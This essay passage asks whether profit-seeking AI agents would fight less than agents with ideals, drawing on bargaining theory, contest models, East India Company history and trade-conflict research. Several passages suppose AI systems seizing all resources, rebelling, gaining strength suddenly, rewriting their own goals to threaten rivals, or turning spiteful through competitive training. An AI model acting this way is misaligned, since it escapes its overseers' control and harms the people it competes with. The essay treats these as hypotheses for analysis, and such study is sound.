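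A could ask B about its costs, but B has a reason to claim they are low even when they are high, so A learns nothing from the answer. Fearon gives the example of July 1914, when German leaders dismissed Russian warnings as bluster. To be believed, a country has to do something that a less determined country would not risk, such as mobilizing its army, and this can cause the war it was trying to avoid.

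A country may also need to hide its strength. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance. Japan had better intelligence and a plan of attack, and it had repeatedly offered to compromise. But the Russians would not have believed a boast about the quality of the Japanese army, and Japan could not have explained its plan without ruining it.

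A commercial motive makes settlement a little easier, because a rival can estimate from rental prices what a computing cluster is worth to a profit-seeker. The rival has no such guide to what a cause is worth to a zealot. But the motive gives an agent no reason to be honest about its strength. A firm that deals with many rivals might also fight one of them at a loss, because a reputation for resisting pressure can win it better terms from the rest.

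Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that information problems would be especially bad between AI systems and humans. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely it is to win a conflict, and the two sides have fought no earlier wars to learn from. Some of the same difficulties would arise between two AI agents.

AI systems might find ways to prove things to each other that humans cannot. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests that two AGIs (AI systems with broadly human abilities or better) could each make a copy of itself and let the copies inspect one another. The copies would report only what the originals needed to know to reach a deal, so neither side would have to reveal its weaknesses. Clifton warns that early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can use such methods, and that a system's willingness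 to fight may be too complex to verify.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions for war, such as private information, are necessary but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If this is right, a researcher comparing commercial agents with other kinds would have to run the same dispute many times and compare how often each kind fights.

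### Promises that will not hold

Even agents that know everything about each other can face a *commitment problem*, where a peaceful deal exists but one side cannot credibly promise to keep it. Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. B would win a fight this year with probability 0.7, but A is about to install a much better model, which will cut B's chance to 0.1. The winner of a fight this year gets both prizes, and a fight in either year reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

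If B attacks now, it can expect 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it keeps the peace, A can give it at most the whole of this year's prize. A could then keep all of next year's prize, because B's 0.1 chance of winning a fight would only cover the cost of fighting. Peace therefore brings B at most 1.0, so B attacks if it cares only about money.

Both sides could have done better than war by agreeing that B would take all of this year's prize and 0.4 of next year's. B would get 1.4 and A would get 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 that A can expect from the war. But when next year comes, a money-maximizing A will have no reason to hand over the 0.4. B knows this, so it goes to war now instead of waiting.

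B could not solve this problem by bargaining harder. Even if B could dictate terms next year, A would fight rather than accept less than 0.8, so B's total could not exceed 1.2. Powell showed that, in general, this kind of war happens when power shifts from one period to the next by more than peace would save. In this example, the value of fighting to A rises by 0.3, from 0.5 now to 0.8 next year, while peace saves only the 0.2 that would be lost in a war.

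A deal would be possible if B's chance of winning declined more slowly. If it fell only to 0.5, B could get as much as 1.4 from peace. Goldstein expects power to shift quickly between humans and AI systems, because new abilities can appear suddenly as developers train larger models and because AI may speed up its own improvement. A company that replaces its agent with a far stronger one overnight would put its rivals in B's position.

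Surprise attacks can cause a similar problem even when power doesn't shift over time. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first but only 0.45 if B does. If fighting costs each side 0.1, A needs a share of at least 0.65 to hold back, while B will hold back only if A's share is at most 0.55, so no division keeps both from attacking. Fearon doubted that this has often been enough to cause a war by itself, since states have lived in peace for years with the same weapons. The problem could matter more for software agents if one can disable another before it has time to respond.

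Fearon suggests that a rising power can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. For example, A could delay installing the better model or share it with B. An enforceable contract would also work, as would a promise from A if A valued keeping its word for its own sake and B could verify this. The last solution complicates the claim about profit-seekers because it depends on A having an ideal.

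### Clashing demands and spite

Being able to make firm promises also creates a new danger. Suppose A's developer builds it never to accept less than 0.65 of the cluster, and B's developer builds it never to accept less than 0.4. Either demand would be reasonable on its own in the original example, where A's share could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. But together they add up to 1.05, so the agents fight over a difference of 0.05. Clifton points out that better ways of making commitments do not remove this risk and could increase it. One partial remedy is for each agent to commit in advance to a fallback procedure in case their demands clash. This work is part of a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, on when research on such remedies would be worth doing.

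Clifton also considers agents that do not mind conflict, or even like it. An unforgiving agent would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than accept terms it dislikes, and a spiteful one wants its opponent to lose. Milder versions of these preferences shrink the bargaining range without eliminating it. If A and B each valued a $1 loss to the other as much as a 50-cent gain for themselves, the range in the original example would shrink from 0.5–0.7 to about 0.57–0.63. If they valued the other's loss as much as their own gain, it would shrink to a single point, because they would care only about the difference between their payoffs, which a fight that hurt both equally would not change.

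A commercial motive rules out spite by definition, which may be its clearest advantage apart from accepting payment. But a developer can lose this advantage by accident. Clifton notes that training that selects agents for how they score relative to their opponents rewards them for hurting those opponents. A company that only wants profit might therefore end up with a spiteful trading agent if it keeps whichever one beats the others.

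A commercially motivated agent might have a commercial reason to adopt other goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an advanced AI might change its own goals to bargain, promise or threaten more effectively. If its rivals could see its goals, a money-maximizer might earn more by giving itself a real desire for revenge, because they would then be more careful about provoking it.

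### Agents that can have enough

The model gives a good deal of support to the opposite view, that profit-seekers are more dangerous because they never have enough. In the original example, a money-maximizing A needed at least 0.5 of the cluster to keep the peace. Suppose A instead needs only 0.2 to finish a task and has no use for more. Any share above 0.2 satisfies it completely, while a fight might leave it with nothing. If B is still a money-maximizer, the range of shares for A that both would accept now runs from 0.2 to 0.7.

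Overconfidence is also less likely to make an agent with a modest goal fight. If A wrongly believed it had a 0.9 chance of winning and wanted as much money as possible, it would demand at least 0.8, which B would refuse. If A only wanted to finish a task, it would still accept 0.2, because settling would guarantee success and fighting would not.

The offer needed to prevent a conflict can depend greatly on how an AI values additional money. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, considers an AI that thinks it has a 50 percent chance of seizing all the resources in the universe. If the AI values each additional dollar equally, humans would have to offer it more than half of everything to keep it from trying. If the value it places on additional dollars falls steeply enough, an offer of about $394 would be enough, even if it thought there was only a 51 percent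 chance that the humans would pay.

That second AI always prefers more money to less, so it could count as commercially motivated, but a small payment is enough to buy it off because it soon has little use for more. A commercial motive therefore doesn't entirely rule out a modest goal, since a developer could try to build a profit-seeker whose interest in profit diminishes sharply. Forethought warns that an agent that is too averse to risk might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to earning a larger payment that it is less sure of receiving, so developers could reduce the risk of rebellion but end up with petty theft.

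A limited goal does not always make an agent safe. Whether it does can depend on timing, as the two-year example shows. If B's task needs only this year's prize, B can finish it and has no reason to attack, however weak it will be next year. But if the task needs even a fifth of next year's prize, B can expect to get none of that prize peacefully, so it attacks now, just as a money-maximizer would. An agent that wants to hold a particular place forever is never finished, and it may see every neighbor that grows stronger as a threat. Even an agent with a small task may try to gather a lot of money and computing power to make sure nothing interferes with the task.

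Some ideals forbid violence altogether. A pacifist agent would not attack in the two-year example, even though attacking is profitable, so it does better than the profit-seeker if we consider only who starts fights. But if it also won't use force to defend itself, and A knows this, A can appropriate the entire cluster just by demanding it, without any destructive conflict. A money-maximizing B in the original example would have kept at least 0.3, because A would have had to give B something to avoid a fight.

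## When taking pays better than trading

An agent can improve its chances of winning a fight by spending on weapons, which gets it a better deal even if it never uses them. Fearon's bargaining model leaves this out because it treats each side's chance of winning as fixed. Economists including Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas have worked out how much a self-interested agent would spend on weapons. Such an agent can produce things or take what others have produced, and it shifts its effort toward whichever brings in more until the last hour of each brings in the same amount.

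In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote that self-interested action could be called war if the people it affected had not consented, and contract if they had (quoted in Skaperdas and Vaidya, *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, 2025). Economists then spent most of the next century studying contract.

### The cost of an armed peace

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe the standard model. Suppose agents A and B each have 100 hours of computing time. An hour of work produces one unit of output. An hour spent on arms produces nothing, but makes the agent better at taking output and holding on to it. (For software agents, arms might be tools for breaking into a rival's systems and keeping the rival out.) No court or police force protects anything, so everything the two produce goes into one pot, and A's share of the pot is

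p1 = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

where F1 and F2 are the amounts A and B spend on arms, and m measures how decisive arms are. Economists call this a contest function. The share can be A's chance of winning the whole pot in a fight, or the portion A gets if the two divide the pot peacefully according to their strength. If fighting destroys nothing, an agent that doesn't mind risk values these equally.

Suppose m is 1, so that each agent's share of the pot is proportional to its arms. If neither spends any time on arms and they split the pot evenly, each gets 100 units. But if B has no arms, A can spend one hour on them and take all 199 units that the two produce. If both spend 10 hours, each gets 90 units, and A could get 113 by spending 20. Each agent can gain by spending more until both spend 50 hours. The pot is then 100 units and each gets 50, while A would get about 49 if it spent either 40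 or 60 hours.

Both agents therefore end up with half of what they could have had. They reach a peaceful deal, as Fearon would expect, but they use up half their resources threatening each other, so the conflict is destructive even though neither attacks.

In general, if each side has R and spends F on arms, the pot is 2(R − F). One more hour spent on arms raises A's share by m/(4F), which is worth m(R − F)/(2F) to A. It also shrinks the pot by one unit, so A loses half a unit. The gain equals the loss when F = mR/(1 + m), which leaves each side with R/(1 + m).

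| How decisive arms are (m) | Share of the pot for a side with twice its rival's arms | Hours each side spends on arms | Units each side ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 54% | 20 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 33 | 67 |
| 1 | 67% | 50 | 50 |

In the model, everything can be seized, the agents choose their arms once and at the same time, and neither can make a binding promise to disarm. Each agent also cares only about its own share. This last assumption describes a commercial motive, so changing it shows what difference the motive makes.

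Suppose A and B both want vaccine doses to exist and don't care who makes them. They would spend nothing on arms, because taking a dose from the other agent does not create another dose. If instead their causes were opposed, and each lost half as much from a unit the other held as it gained from a unit of its own, they would each spend 75 hours on arms and end up with 25 units each. Profit-seekers would spend more on arms than the first pair and less than the second, so the model supports the claim that a profit motive reduces conflict only when the alternative is a pair of agents whose ideals clash.

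### Why the weaker side arms more

Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that the poorer side in a conflict often gains ground on the richer one, because it has reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting.

Suppose A has 140 hours, B has 60, and m is still 1. An extra hour of arms brings both the same gain and takes the same amount from production, so each spends 50 hours on arms. That is more than four-fifths of B's time but only about a third of A's. A produces 90 units and B produces 10, but because their output is insecure, each ends up with 50 and A loses its advantage.

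If A has 180 hours and B has 20, B has too few hours to match A's arms. B puts all 20 hours into arms and produces nothing, while A puts in about 43. B still ends up with about 43 of the units A produces, more than twice what B could have produced in safety.

Hirshleifer noted that the paradox has limits: when conflict is decisive enough, the richer side gains relative to the poorer one. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of university lecture notes, covers a version where the two sides compete for an outside prize, such as a disputed oil field. If fighting skills are equal and the prize is worth more than four times what the poorer side owns, that side runs out of money before it can match its rival, and gets less.

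Differences in skill have a more troubling effect, because they can leave the less productive side richer. Suppose A and B again have 100 hours each, but A produces four units an hour and B produces one. With secure property, A would have 400 units and B would have 100. Without it, A spends only 42 hours on arms, because it gives up four units of output for each of them, while B spends 83. B then gets two-thirds of the combined output, or 167 units, and A gets 83. Garfinkel and Skaperdas see the same pattern in much of human history, when kings and knights lived better than the peasants who fed them.

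A commercial motive may not be enough to prevent conflict. The agent that is worst at producing has the most to gain from theft, so a profit-seeking agent that keeps losing customers to a better rival may find that sabotage is its most profitable option.

### What reduces arming

As the table shows, agents spend less on arms when arms are less decisive. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer concluded that a world without authority can be fairly stable, but only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone earns enough to survive. Otherwise it may collapse into disorder or give way to a hierarchy. This suggests that stability among software agents depends heavily on whether a slightly better attacker can take everything or only a little more.

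Protecting property also helps. In a version of the model by Skaperdas and Vaidya, spending on arms is proportional to the share of income that can be seized. If 5 percent of all income were open to seizure and two sides divided it according to their arms, they would together spend 2.5 percent of all income on arms. World military spending was about 2.3 percent of output in 2023. The match is partly luck, since the world has more than two armed powers and also spends a lot on police and locks. But it suggests the world is a long way from the worked example, where half of all income goes to arms.

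Norms can have the same effect as laws. If two agents always split a disputed pot evenly, whatever weapons they hold, neither has any reason to buy weapons. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that this norm works between self-interested agents only if a fight would destroy at least half of the pot. If 60 percent would survive, an agent that secretly bought a single weapon could attack its unarmed rival and get 60 percent instead of 50.

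More destructive weapons can therefore let agents keep the peace with fewer arms. Suppose a fight would destroy half the pot, and A and B agree to share equally what they save by not fighting. That half of the pot is then split equally, regardless of how heavily each is armed. With m at 1, each agent devotes 33 hours to arms instead of 50 and ends up with 67 units.

A higher price for a disputed resource encourages fighting over it. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite research by Dube and Vargas on Colombia, where the price of oil rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005. Paramilitary attacks rose by an additional 14 percent in the average oil-producing municipality. Opening a country to trade can therefore leave it worse off if foreign buyers raise the price of a resource that armed groups are fighting over.

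Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that valuing the future can make agents more likely to fight, although Salib and Goldstein's argument for trade with AIs depends on both sides valuing future deals. Suppose two agents dispute a prize of 200 units this year and another next year, and m is 1. A war now would destroy 10 percent of both prizes and eliminate the loser for good, so each agent can expect half of the remaining 360 units, or 180. If they share peacefully, each gets 100 units a year but has to spend 45 on arms next year, which leaves 155. (They spend the same on arms this year either way.) Both prefer war because the winner never has to arm again. They would settle if war destroyed more than 20 percent of the prizes, or if they cared little about next year.

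The difference is that contracts are enforceable in Salib and Goldstein's argument. If a promise to disarm can't be enforced, a patient profit-seeker may decide that getting rid of its rival is a good investment.

### Companies with armies

In the seventeenth century, European rulers gave some merchants the legal right to choose between trade and war. The English East India Company (founded in 1600) and the Dutch East India Company (1602) had shareholders, boards of directors and a monopoly on their home country's trade with Asia. They could also raise armies, sign treaties and fight non-European states. *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) calls such organizations company-states and describes profit as their overriding goal. *Outsourcing Empire* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) develops the argument at book length.

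The historian Frederic Lane explained why a merchant might want an army. Anyone shipping pepper across the Indian Ocean had to pay for protection, through armed escorts, tolls or bribes. Suppose two merchants sell at the same price, but one pays $20 a sack for protection and the other pays $30. The first keeps an extra $10 a sack. Lane called this extra profit a protection rent, a central idea in his collection *Profits from Power*. Phillips and Sharman argue that the company-states outcompeted unarmed merchants partly because supplying their own protection was cheaper and more reliable than hiring it.

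A company that already owns warships can also use them to raise its competitors' costs. The Dutch company attacked rival traders so often that the Portuguese called its men pirates. Jan Pieterszoon Coen, its governor-general during the Banda conquest, thought that "trade without war or war without trade cannot be maintained," because profits had to pay for the weapons that protected them.

The company can also make protection a business by charging other people for it. It is hard to say when such a charge becomes robbery. Lane (1958), in *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence*, reserved "plunder" for taking so much that the victims can no longer both keep paying and keep producing. He was inclined to count anything less as payment for protection, even if the collector was the main threat. This standard is very generous, since it would count most extortion as a sale. But it separates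 collectors who want to be paid again next year from those who do not, and the companies behaved in both ways.

### Nutmeg

The Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, were the world's only source of nutmeg and mace. The Dutch company wanted to be the only buyer, so it pressed Bandanese leaders to sign contracts promising it their whole crop. The islanders kept selling to English and Asian merchants, some of whom brought food the islands needed. According to an Indonesian article translated by Histori Bersama, the Dutch could not win the trade commercially because their prices compared badly with those of the English and local traders. Coen concluded that the company could get its monopoly only by removing the Bandanese.

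In 1621 he invaded with more than 1,600 European soldiers. His forces killed, enslaved or deported most of the population. By a common estimate, only about 1,000 of the islands' about 15,000 people remained. The company then divided the land into plantations and brought in enslaved workers. *The Perkeniersstelsel* (Hsu, 2021) describes this system as a means of securing the monopoly. Large-scale nutmeg production stayed on the islands until the early nineteenth century.

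The theory explains this uncomfortably well. The Dutch were worse than their competitors at trading but much better at fighting, so their advantage lay in force. The war destroyed little that the company valued, since the company wanted the trees and thought it could replace the people. Conquest also gave it control over how much nutmeg reached the rest of the world, which ordinary purchases could not. A peaceful deal might have given the company the same control, but only if the Bandanese kept turning away better offers, and the company did not trust them to do so.

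Money may not have been the only motive, since Coen may well have wanted revenge. The Histori Bersama article recounts that Bandanese leaders lured a Dutch admiral and more than two dozen of his men into a trap and killed them, and that Coen, then the admiral's secretary, witnessed it. But Miske (2023) describes the purpose of the conquest as ensuring a monopoly, and revenge does not explain why the company kept running the plantations for generations.

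### The revenues of Bengal

The English company was much less violent for its first 150 years, mainly because it was weak. The Mughal emperor ruled more than 100 million people and had hundreds of thousands of cavalry. The company rarely had more than a thousand troops in India before 1750, according to historian Linda Colley's review of *Outsourcing Empire* in the London Review of Books. One of its early agents wrote of doing business "with a great deal of submission and not much charge".

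Mughal power declined in the eighteenth century, and the company came to rely more on its army. In 1757 its forces under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, helped by a conspiracy among the ruler's commanders. Eight years later the emperor granted the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Clive told the directors to expect a net gain of about £1.65 million a year. By 1815 the company had an army of a quarter of a million men.

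The conquest let the company buy Bengal's textiles with taxes it collected from Bengalis, instead of with silver it shipped in. Weavers were still paid for their cloth, so each sale looked like an exchange, but the company had obtained the money by appropriation.

A famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, who became governor soon afterward, estimated that it killed at least a third of the population, though some later historians think the number was lower. Hastings also reported that the company collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine, because it kept up the old level by force. Under Lane's definition, this comes close to plunder. It was cruel and arguably also poor business, because a tax collector who planned for future revenue would have let the survivors recover.

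Conquest was less profitable than Clive had promised. Wars and administration absorbed much of the revenue, and in 1773 the company needed a £1.4 million loan from the British government. Phillips and Sharman write that for most of the eighteenth century the Dutch company spent more on governing its growing territory than it earned from trade, and by 1800 it was bankrupt.

### Directors at home and agents abroad

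Defenders of the claim about profit-seekers could say, with some truth, that the companies' owners never wanted most of these wars. A review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, quotes Phillips and Sharman's observation that directors "jealously sought to minimize military and administrative overheads". The Dutch West India Company captured half of Brazil from the Portuguese from 1630 onward but had lost it by the mid-1650s. Phillips and Sharman attribute the loss largely to disputes within the company, after its powerful Amsterdam directors and shareholders decided that peace would be more profitable.

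The directors had limited control over their employees in Asia, who could be up to 18 months' travel away. Colley quotes a Dutch official as saying that the gentlemen at home decided things as they saw fit, while the men on the spot did as they thought best. These employees could also get rich from a war that the shareholders paid for. After Plassey, Clive personally received about £234,000 from the ruler he had helped to install.

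This defense supports the directors better than it supports the claim, because Clive wanted money too. His case is a more extreme version of Adam Smith's complaint, since the person who profited from the war did not pay for it. If many people in a company are trying to get rich, the company's interest in avoiding expensive wars may have little effect on what any of them does.

Directors were not always the cautious ones either. In the 1680s Josiah Child, who dominated the English company from London, backed a war against the Mughal Empire that ended with the company paying an indemnity and asking for the emperor's pardon. Owners who disliked the cost of conquest were usually happy to keep the proceeds. In 1766, the year after the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, its shareholders voted to raise their dividend from 6 to 10 percent.

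An AI agent cannot enrich itself unless someone lets it own money, and its owner can check on it in seconds. Both differences should make it less likely to act as Clive did. But a developer who rewards an agent for this quarter's revenue and charges the legal bills to another department puts it in much the same position as Clive.

### What the companies show about motive

The history shows that profit-seekers don't always prefer trade to violence. It is consistent with the narrower claim that a profit-seeker fights only when fighting is more profitable than the best available deal. Coen believed that it was, and he was probably right about the nutmeg monopoly. Much therefore depends on how fighting compares with trading, and to a well-armed company facing a weak supplier, conquest could look more profitable for decades.

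The Hudson's Bay Company, which traded furs in what is now Canada, had much the same commercial motive as the Dutch company but operated in different circumstances. Its 1670 charter also let it keep an army and fight indigenous peoples, yet it conquered no equivalent of Banda, and Phillips and Sharman credit its success more to diplomacy than to war. It depended almost entirely on Cree and other indigenous hunters for its pelts, and it could not seize their knowledge and labor across half a continent the way soldiers could seize a nutmeg grove. The company was also small, with only about 60 agents in the 1670s, so it may have lacked the means to fight as well as the incentive.

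The English company wanted profit both before and after 1757, but the strength of the empire it faced changed. Here too, the circumstances version of the claim explains the history better than the motive version.

The Royal African Company, another English company-state, was also too weak to conquer much in West Africa, so it relied on local rulers' protection and networks. According to the Independent Institute's account of the book, it shipped about 188,000 enslaved people, more than any other European company. If it had fought more with the rulers who supplied it, fewer people might have been enslaved.

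The Estado da India, the Portuguese crown's empire in Asia, is the closest comparison to the Dutch East India Company that had a partly different motive. According to Phillips and Sharman, the crown treated its income from spices as a means of fighting Islam. Although the company fought for profit and the Portuguese fought partly for their faith, the company was hardly more peaceful. In the first half of the seventeenth century it took Malacca, the Spice Islands and a string of ports from the Portuguese.

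Phillips and Sharman think the company won partly because it was better run. Portuguese officials served three-year terms and had no personal stake in the crown's revenue, so many kept it for themselves, and the army ran short of money. A commercial motive can therefore make an organization better at fighting as well as more careful about when to fight. But the comparison is a poor test of which motive causes more wars. The Dutch were fighting for independence from the Habsburgs, who also ruled Portugal until 1640, so the company had both political and commercial reasons to attack the Portuguese.

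Brazil offers some evidence on the other side. The Amsterdam directors gave up on a war once they thought peace would be more profitable, which a crusading order might have refused to do. But one case is weak evidence, and simulations in which AI agents can rob each other allow a cleaner comparison.

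## Whether states that trade more fight less

The chartered companies provide only a handful of cases, but 200 countries form 19,900 pairs, and records of their trade and disputes go back to the nineteenth century. Since about 1980, economists and political scientists have used these records to test whether pairs that trade more fight less. Most studies find that they do, but researchers have argued for decades about how to measure trade, which pairs to include, and whether trade leads to peace or the reverse.

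### What a war costs in lost trade

The usual explanation is opportunity cost, which is what someone gives up by choosing one course over another. Polachek (2007), in *How trade affects international interactions*, argues that a country under attack retaliates by cutting its trade with the attacker, so the more the attacker was gaining from that trade, the more it loses by attacking.

In Fearon's bargaining model, lost trade adds to each side's cost of fighting and so widens the range of settlements both sides prefer to war. This wider range alone does not explain why trade would prevent wars, because such settlements exist whenever fighting is costly, even without trade.

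Trade can prevent a fight when one side is unsure of the other's costs. In the earlier example, A did not know whether fighting would cost B 0.1 or 0.3, and it risked a fight because a bold demand brought it 0.74 on average, against 0.7 from a safe one. Now suppose a fight would also cost each side 0.1 in lost trade. A can then safely demand 0.8, while the bold demand, now for the whole prize, brings an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. A therefore makes the safe demand, and B accepts it without a fight.

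Trade helps less with commitment problems. In the two-year example, B could expect 1.3 from attacking A, which was about to become much stronger, and at most 1.0 from waiting. To prevent the attack, trade would have to be worth more than 0.3 to B, three times what B would lose from the fighting itself. Trade could also be the reason A is getting stronger. Zeng (2024), in *Microchips and sneakers*, argues that trade gives states more to lose from war but also makes them more powerful, which can cancel or even reverse its peaceful effect.

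All of this assumes that war interrupts trade. According to *Conflicts and the New Scramble for African Resources* (2024), the economists Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor found that trade between countries at war falls by 85 percent and their trade with neutral countries falls by 12 percent. But other researchers have found much smaller losses. *Rivalries war and trade* attributes the mixed results partly to the short periods studied and to samples limited to major powers and neighbors.

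A government also has less reason to avoid a war if it expects the lost trade to recover quickly. *Come sail your ships around me* (2026) examines one of the worst shipping disruptions in decades and finds that trade between the affected countries recovered within months because shipping companies adapted.

### How researchers test the idea

Studies of trade and conflict usually observe pairs of states, called *dyads*, once a year. France and Germany in 1955 are one observation, and the same pair in 1956 is another. For each observation, the researcher records how much the two states traded and whether they had a *militarized interstate dispute*, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against the other. The most severe disputes are full-scale wars, which the standard dataset defines as conflicts that kill at least 1,000 military personnel.

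Researchers count disputes mainly because wars are rare. *Trade and War, Revisited* (Ito, 2025) uses 267,344 observations from 1976 to 2014, each covering one state's behavior toward another in one year. Only 1,178 of them, or 0.44 percent, involve a dispute, and 90 involve a war. But in most of these studies, a naval patrol that fires warning shots counts as much as an invasion.

The most common measure of trade between two states is its total value divided by gross domestic product (GDP). Each state has its own ratio, and researchers generally use the lower one because they expect the less dependent state to be freer to start a fight. If Belgium and the United States trade $50 billion, this is a much smaller share of the American economy than of the Belgian one, so the American ratio represents the pair.

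Finally, the researcher estimates how the risk of a dispute changes with trade among pairs of states that are similar in other ways. These usually include whether the two share a border, how far apart they are, how evenly matched their forces are, whether both are democracies, and whether they are allies. Much of the debate is about which factors belong on this list.

### Opposite findings

*Conflict and Trade* (Polachek, 1980) was one of the first statistical tests of whether states that trade more fight less, using ten years of data on 30 countries. Polachek scored reported events between each pair of countries from friendly to hostile, then measured conflict by subtracting the friendly events from the hostile ones. Doubling a pair's trade was associated with a 15 to 19 percent drop in this measure.

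Many of the scored events were diplomatic, so a lower score does not necessarily mean fewer wars, and its link to trade is weak evidence about violence. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, find that most of the hostility in their own measure comes from routine diplomacy, which has no effect on trade, while military conflict and hostility over trade have large effects.

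In a 1997 study of disputes between 1950 and 1985, the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett introduced the practice of comparing pairs of states by the lower of their two trade-to-GDP ratios. Pairs with a higher ratio had fewer disputes. The Cold War could have explained this, since it divided the world into two hostile blocs that traded little with each other. In *The Kantian Peace* (1999), Oneal and Russett extended the data back to 1885 and found the same pattern outside the Cold War.

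Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, had already reported nearly the opposite for an overlapping period. Her data covered 1870 to 1938 and included 14,341 observations, 270 disputes and 14 wars. After she controlled for shared borders, democracy, relative power and alliances, pairs of states with extensive economic ties were more likely to have disputes. The relationship was curved, with fewer disputes at low to moderate interdependence and more at extreme interdependence. In her 2002 book *The Liberal Illusion*, she extended the analysis to the decades after the Second World War and was similarly skeptical.

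Barbieri found no effect on wars, but 14 wars are too few to rule out an effect. Her result on disputes is harder to dismiss, and a plausible explanation is that countries that deal with each other constantly have more to quarrel about.

### Why the answers differ

Barbieri divided a pair's trade by each country's total trade instead of by its GDP. The choice sounds minor, but it can reverse which of two countries appears more dependent. Here are two invented economies that trade with the same neighbor:

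| | GDP | Total trade | Trade with neighbor | Share of GDP | Share of total trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open economy | $100 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion | 5% | 10% |
| Closed economy | $100 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | 2.5% | 50% |

The open economy would lose twice as much as the closed one if trade with the neighbor stopped. But measured by the neighbor's share of total trade, the closed economy looks five times as dependent, mainly because it trades so little overall.

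Gartzke and Li (2003), in *Measure for Measure*, showed that this could account for the disagreement. A country's trade with a partner as a share of GDP equals the partner's share of its total trade multiplied by its openness, meaning total trade divided by GDP. (For the open economy, 10 percent of 50 percent is 5 percent.) Countries that do a large share of their trade with one partner tend to be less open, and less open countries have more disputes. When Gartzke and Li tested both measures, trade with a partner was associated with fewer disputes when measured as a share of GDP and with more when measured as a share of total trade.

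Barbieri and Peters (2003), in *Measure for Mis-measure*, objected that Gartzke and Li had used measures incompatible with Barbieri's, and reported that interdependence between two countries was still associated with more conflict after they controlled for openness. They agreed that openness itself promotes peace. Hegre (2005), in *Identifying How Trade Matters in Empirical Studies of Interstate Conflict*, thought that some of Gartzke and Li's conclusions held only under very restrictive assumptions.

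Trade as a share of GDP seems the better measure for testing opportunity cost, because it is closer to what a country would lose. But Polachek points out that the ratio can change because either trade or GDP changes, so he prefers to use the amount of trade and control for GDP separately. He also notes that the theory is about the gains from trade, which almost nobody measures. Losing $5 billion of oil that it cannot replace hurts a country more than losing $5 billion of shirts that it could buy elsewhere at nearly the same price.

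The choice of pairs also affects the results. Bolivia and Nepal have never fought, but that has little to do with trade, since neither could easily reach the other. Many researchers therefore keep only "politically relevant" pairs, which share a border or include a major power. This is reasonable if the question is whether trade restrains states that could fight, but the results then apply to a minority of the world's pairs, though these account for most of the disputes.

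Missing trade data can also bias the results. Many pairs of states have no trade figure for a given year, so researchers have to drop them, estimate the figure or assume it was zero. If the missing pairs are mostly enemies that do not publish their trade, counting them as zeros makes low trade appear linked to conflict, and dropping them hides some of the evidence that trade reduces conflict. If they are mostly small, distant countries with no reason to fight, counting them as zeros makes low trade appear linked to peace.

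The last disagreement over method is about repeated observations of the same pair of states. The United States and Canada from 1950 to 1985 provide 36 observations, one for each year, but these are hardly independent, because a pair that has been at peace for decades will probably be at peace next year. Nathaniel Beck, Jonathan Katz and Richard Tucker made this point in *Taking Time Seriously* (1998) and reanalyzed Oneal and Russett's data, adding the number of years since each pair's last dispute. The effect of democracy remained, but the effect of trade disappeared.

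This was a serious objection, and most later studies control for years of peace. Russett and Oneal (1999) replied to it and to Barbieri in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, using data for 1950 to 1992, and concluded that trade still reduces conflict. Controlling for years of peace can also hide a real effect. If trade kept a pair of states at peace for 30 years, comparing that pair only with others that have been at peace as long leaves out much of trade's effect.

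*The Trading Peace*, a textbook chapter, shows how much these choices matter. It first analyzes data for 1950 to 2014 using Oneal and Russett's measure. Trade went with less conflict, but the result was not statistically significant. Between 35 and 65 percent of pairs of states had no recorded trade, depending on the year, so the second model compared pairs that traded at all with pairs that did not. The pairs that traded were significantly more likely to fight. Ranking the trading pairs by their interdependence gave no significant result. A fourth model, which treated the repeated observations of each pair differently, gave a significant association between trade and less conflict. The chapter describes this search as "p-hacking", adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result, and advises readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

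### Whether peace causes trade

Even a consistent link between trade and peace would not show that trade causes peace. Companies avoid places where they expect a war, and governments impose embargoes on their enemies. Pairs of states at peace could therefore trade more even if trade did nothing to prevent conflict.

Comparing this year's disputes with last year's trade helps only a little to separate cause from effect, because merchants can anticipate conflict. If they cancel orders in 1913 because they expect a war, the fall in trade comes before the war without causing it. The same doubt applies to a 1982 study by Mark Gasiorowski and Polachek, which found that trade in recent quarters helped to predict conflict more consistently than recent conflict helped to predict trade.

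Researchers have more often tried to estimate both effects together. In one equation, trade depends on conflict and other factors, and in a second, conflict depends on trade and other factors. To separate the two effects, researchers need a variable that affects trade but has no other connection with conflict, and another that affects conflict but has no other connection with trade. Such variables are hard to find. Polachek used the number of highway vehicles, school enrollment and electricity production to predict trade. But countries with more cars and schools are richer, and rich countries may fight less for other reasons.

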